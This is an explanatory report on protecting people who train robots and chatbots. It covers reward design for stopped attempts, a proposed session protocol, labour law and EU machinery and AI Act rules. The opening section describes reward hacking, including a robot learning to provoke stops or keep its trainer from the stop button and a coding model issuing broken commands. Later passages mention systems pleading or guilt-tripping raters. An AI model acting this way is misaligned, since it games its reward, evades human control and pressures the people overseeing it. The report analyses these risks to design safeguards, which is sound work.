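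Deleting stopped attempts could also teach the robot to provoke stops. If it is heading for a reward of −0.4, being stopped spares it the penalty. Cursor's coding model learned to issue broken commands for a similar reason.

One solution is to give a stopped attempt the reward the software predicted just before the stop, 0.6 or −0.4 in these examples. If the predictions are accurate, the robot neither gains nor loses on average by being stopped. But a stop often means that the robot did something dangerous, which this method doesn't penalize. Reviewers could penalize dangerous movements separately, using recordings of all attempts, including those that nobody stopped. The robot would then lose reward for the movement itself, so keeping the trainer away from the button wouldn't help it.

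### A protocol for training sessions

The following protocol is a proposal. The evidence supports some of its rules, but nobody has tested the whole set, and most of the exact numbers are matters of judgement.

| Item | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person explains that the system learns and may try to influence the trainer | Evidence that telling people they are teaching does no measurable harm; the warning about influence is judgement |
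| Time limit | At most 45 minutes at a screen or 10 in a headset before a break, and four hours a day | Evidence on when discomfort begins; the daily limit is judgement |
| Breaks | 15 paid minutes away from the equipment | Judgement |
| Questions from the system | At most ten an hour, between attempts, except to warn of danger | Evidence that constant questions annoy people; the number is judgement |
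| Second observer | Someone outside the robot's reach watches the trainer and can stop the session | Judgement |
| After a stop | No pleas, guilt or attempts to bargain | Evidence that pleas keep some people from switching a robot off; nobody has tested a ban |
| Complaints | A private channel to someone outside the project | Judgement |
| Records | Every stop, refusal and changed score, with what the system did just before | Judgement |

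The limits on how long trainers work before a break are shorter than the average times after which robot operators reported discomfort. Some operators wearing headsets felt discomfort within ten minutes, so trainers should be free to stop earlier. The daily limit halves the data from each operator compared with eight hours of training a day.

The second observer shouldn't be responsible for meeting a data target, since that would give them a reason to let a tired trainer continue. Everyone should practise using the stop before the first session, because half the people who tried to switch off the Nao robot, whether it pleaded or stayed silent, failed at the first attempt.

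Records of changed scores can reveal pressure on raters. If raters change 40 scores after the system responds, and raise 36 of them, someone should read the responses. They may contain guilt trips, or correct explanations of why the first score was wrong.

The same records could also harm trainers. A manager could use them to give less work to the people who stop most often, and others would soon learn not to stop. Managers should see only totals for large groups, and nobody should use the records to set pay or shifts.

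### How the law treats different trainers

A trainer's legal protection depends heavily on their role.

| Role | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer's duty to keep work safe | Fear of losing the job can make consent less than free |
| Contractor | The contract and product-safety rules | Employers' safety duties may not apply, and the client can stop offering work |
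| Study participant | Ethics review, informed consent and the right to leave | Company product tests may be exempt |
| Ordinary user | Product and consumer law, and in the EU a ban on harmful manipulation | They may not know that they are training anything |

In the United States, the main regulation on research with people is the Common Rule. It generally requires an ethics review and informed consent, and lets participants leave without penalty. But it mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that tests its chatbot with its own money is usually not covered.

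Even in universities, it is often unclear whether raters count as research subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains that this depends on whether the data and the analysis are about the raters themselves. Asking a rater whether a program works produces data about the program, while asking how tired they are produces data about them. The paper also identifies a loophole that lets researchers avoid oversight by splitting data collection and analysis into separate studies.

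This test fits robot training badly. If researchers analyse only how often the robot picks up a cup, the person beside it may not count as a subject, even though the robot's arm could break their wrist.

Workplace safety law addresses that danger more directly. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect employees from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty fits injuries from a robot arm better than sustained pressure from a chatbot, and it doesn't extend to genuinely independent contractors in the same way. The EU's broader 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, and protects workers from being penalized if they leave their post in serious and imminent danger. But it excludes domestic servants, who may be the people training a household robot.

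### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must not change its own settings in hazardous ways, even during its learning phase. Nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has told it to stop. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

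The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible. They must avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, and avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. Current methods for training robots with human corrections seem hard to reconcile with this, since an operator may have to watch for danger for an hour or more.

Manufacturers must make it possible to keep data on the safety decisions of such machines for one year, and logs of interventions and safety-software versions for five years. These records are only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so these provisions give an injured trainer no right to see them.

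The regulation doesn't cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, where much of the riskiest training happens. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU electrical-safety or radio-equipment laws, which may include some home robots. It does apply to companies that build machines for their own use, so a robot maker can't avoid it simply by keeping its robots in its own training centre.

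*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, under a July 2026 change to EU law, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves workers' protection unsettled for two years. They are right that nobody yet knows how strong the new requirements will be. But the AI Act's own rules for AI in such products also do not apply until 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The change therefore creates uncertainty about future protection more than it removes protection workers already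 had.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A safety shield would qualify, but a learned policy that only picks up cups probably wouldn't, even if its mistakes could hurt someone.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

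Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out how the European Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

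A company can break the ban by accident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a harmful effect is enough, even without intent. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, likewise reads the draft guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive. The ban could therefore cover manipulation that a model learned from users' ratings. A chatbot that persuades someone to return to drugs might well meet the threshold of significant harm, but one that makes a user feel guilty enough to give it an undeserved thumbs up almost certainly wouldn't.

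Paid raters who train a model before its release get less protection. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The Act has strong rules on such testing for certain high-risk systems. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Withdrawing must not put them at a disadvantage, according to the consent rules reproduced by Springlex. These are good rules for any training session, but the European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that they cover high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. Most ordinary chatbots and household robots aren't on that list.

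The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. So an employer probably couldn't let a robot treat an operator's annoyed expression as a bad score, though a household robot could learn from its owner's grimace. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since the 2026 changes they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

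### When the pressure comes from the employer

An employer can coerce a trainer even if the system's output contains no requests. For example, a platform can threaten to stop sending work to a rater who complains.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria, sudden loss of access to work and a lack of mental health protection. Some workers value the flexibility, but a rater who can choose their hours may still be afraid to refuse a task. Because both organisations campaign for these workers, the report is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

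Trainers may have little freedom to refuse work even when it pays well. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), better-paid trainers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates in a difficult job market. People with few alternatives may accept long sessions or distressing material they would otherwise turn down.

Robot companies also want recordings of ordinary work. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that factory workers in India are being asked to wear cameras while they work. No robot is present to injure or persuade them, but they may find it hard to refuse a request at work, even if the recordings could help replace them. Some have resisted, as Yadav (2026) describes in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*. Employers could also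 use the cameras to monitor who works slowly or takes extra breaks.

Demand for such data will probably grow. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) write in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* that investment in robotics startups rose by 185% in 2026, to about $10 billion a quarter. They argue for stronger labour laws and more power for workers.

Collective agreements could set limits before the law does. Some US union contracts already have provisions on automated management and surveillance. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* examines these provisions through a survey of union members. A similar contract for robot training could forbid using recordings for discipline and guarantee full pay after a refusal.

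Contractors often work for a supplier instead of the company whose system they train. *AI's Dark Secrets* (Cairo Review of Global Affairs, 2026) argues that multinational companies should be accountable for the wellbeing of data workers around the world. An AI company could start by requiring its suppliers to follow a session protocol and paying them enough to do so.

Workers in one country have little bargaining power if the company can move the work to another. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes a new initiative, Data Workers United, that aims to connect data workers internationally and support them in labour disputes. This could make it harder for companies to hire elsewhere when workers in one place refuse.
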